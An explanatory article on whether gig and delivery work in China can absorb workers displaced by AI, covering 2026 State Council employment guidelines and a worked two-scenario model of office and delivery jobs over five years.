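The news site Semafor reports that more than 200 million people in China do flexible work, and that such jobs have absorbed many of the unemployed. No one knows how many of these workers lost earlier jobs to AI or robots. Experts now doubt that the gig economy can take many more people, and the numbers of ride-hailing drivers, truck drivers and livestreamers are falling.

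The idea that AI will reach these occupations at the same time as office jobs has less support. So far, job advertisements in China have shifted towards manual, on-site work. Baslandze and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Liu and others predict that AI will raise relative demand for occupations whose workers are lower paid, less educated and more often male, as they are in food delivery. Cai also expects white-collar jobs to go first, and manual jobs to follow as AI is combined with robots.

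Driverless vehicles can still threaten jobs that score low on exposure to language models. In Wuhan, a public outcry over robotaxis led officials to take AI's threat to jobs more seriously, according to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*.

In October 2026 the State Council issued guidelines on AI and employment. It wants companies to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous, and wants its pace carefully controlled in labour-intensive industries, according to Yicai's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). It also wants a system to assess the risk to jobs and stronger social security for flexible workers, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026). Farquharson considers such a clear call for caution new, although the government still strongly favours adopting AI. If local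 officials follow the guidelines, couriers and drivers may keep their jobs longer than the technology alone would allow.

Delivery could still fail as a refuge if former office workers arrive faster than orders grow.

### Two scenarios

Suppose a city has 300,000 office workers and 100,000 delivery workers. AI reduces the labour needed for a given amount of office work by 8% a year, and the labour needed per delivery order falls by 4% a year. Both rates are assumptions, not forecasts, and only demand differs between the scenarios.

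| | Demand keeps up | Demand falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in office work that customers want | 9% | 3% |
| Yearly growth in delivery orders | 4.5% | 2% |
| Office jobs after five years | 304,000 | 229,000 |
| Delivery jobs after five years | 102,000 | 90,000 |
| Change in jobs, both groups | +6,000 | −81,000 |

The first scenario requires customers to respond strongly to lower prices. If wages make up 60% of the cost of office services and companies pass on the whole saving, prices fall by 4.8% a year. Demand has to grow by 8.7% a year to keep all the office jobs. If demand would have grown by 3% a year anyway, customers have to buy about 1.15% more for every 1% fall in price. That seems possible for software or design, where many people want more than they can afford. It is less likely for bookkeeping, because a company needs only one set of annual accounts however cheap they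 become.

In the second scenario, 71,000 office jobs disappear. For delivery to employ everyone who held them and keep its own workers, orders would have to grow by about 16% a year. Parcel volume grew faster than that during the boom, so delivery might have taken on that many people then, but it could not at the 2026 growth rate.

An ageing population would make the second scenario less severe. If the number of people who want these jobs shrinks by 1% a year, about 20,000 fewer people will want them after five years, which would offset roughly a quarter of the losses. New occupations could offset more, but nobody knows how many there will be or how soon they will appear.

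The job losses might hardly appear in dismissal figures. If 10% of office workers retire or leave each year, companies can cut their office staff by about 5% a year without dismissing anyone, by replacing only about half of those who go. Experienced employees would keep their jobs, but graduates looking for their first job would find fewer openings, and they have no contract for the courts to protect.
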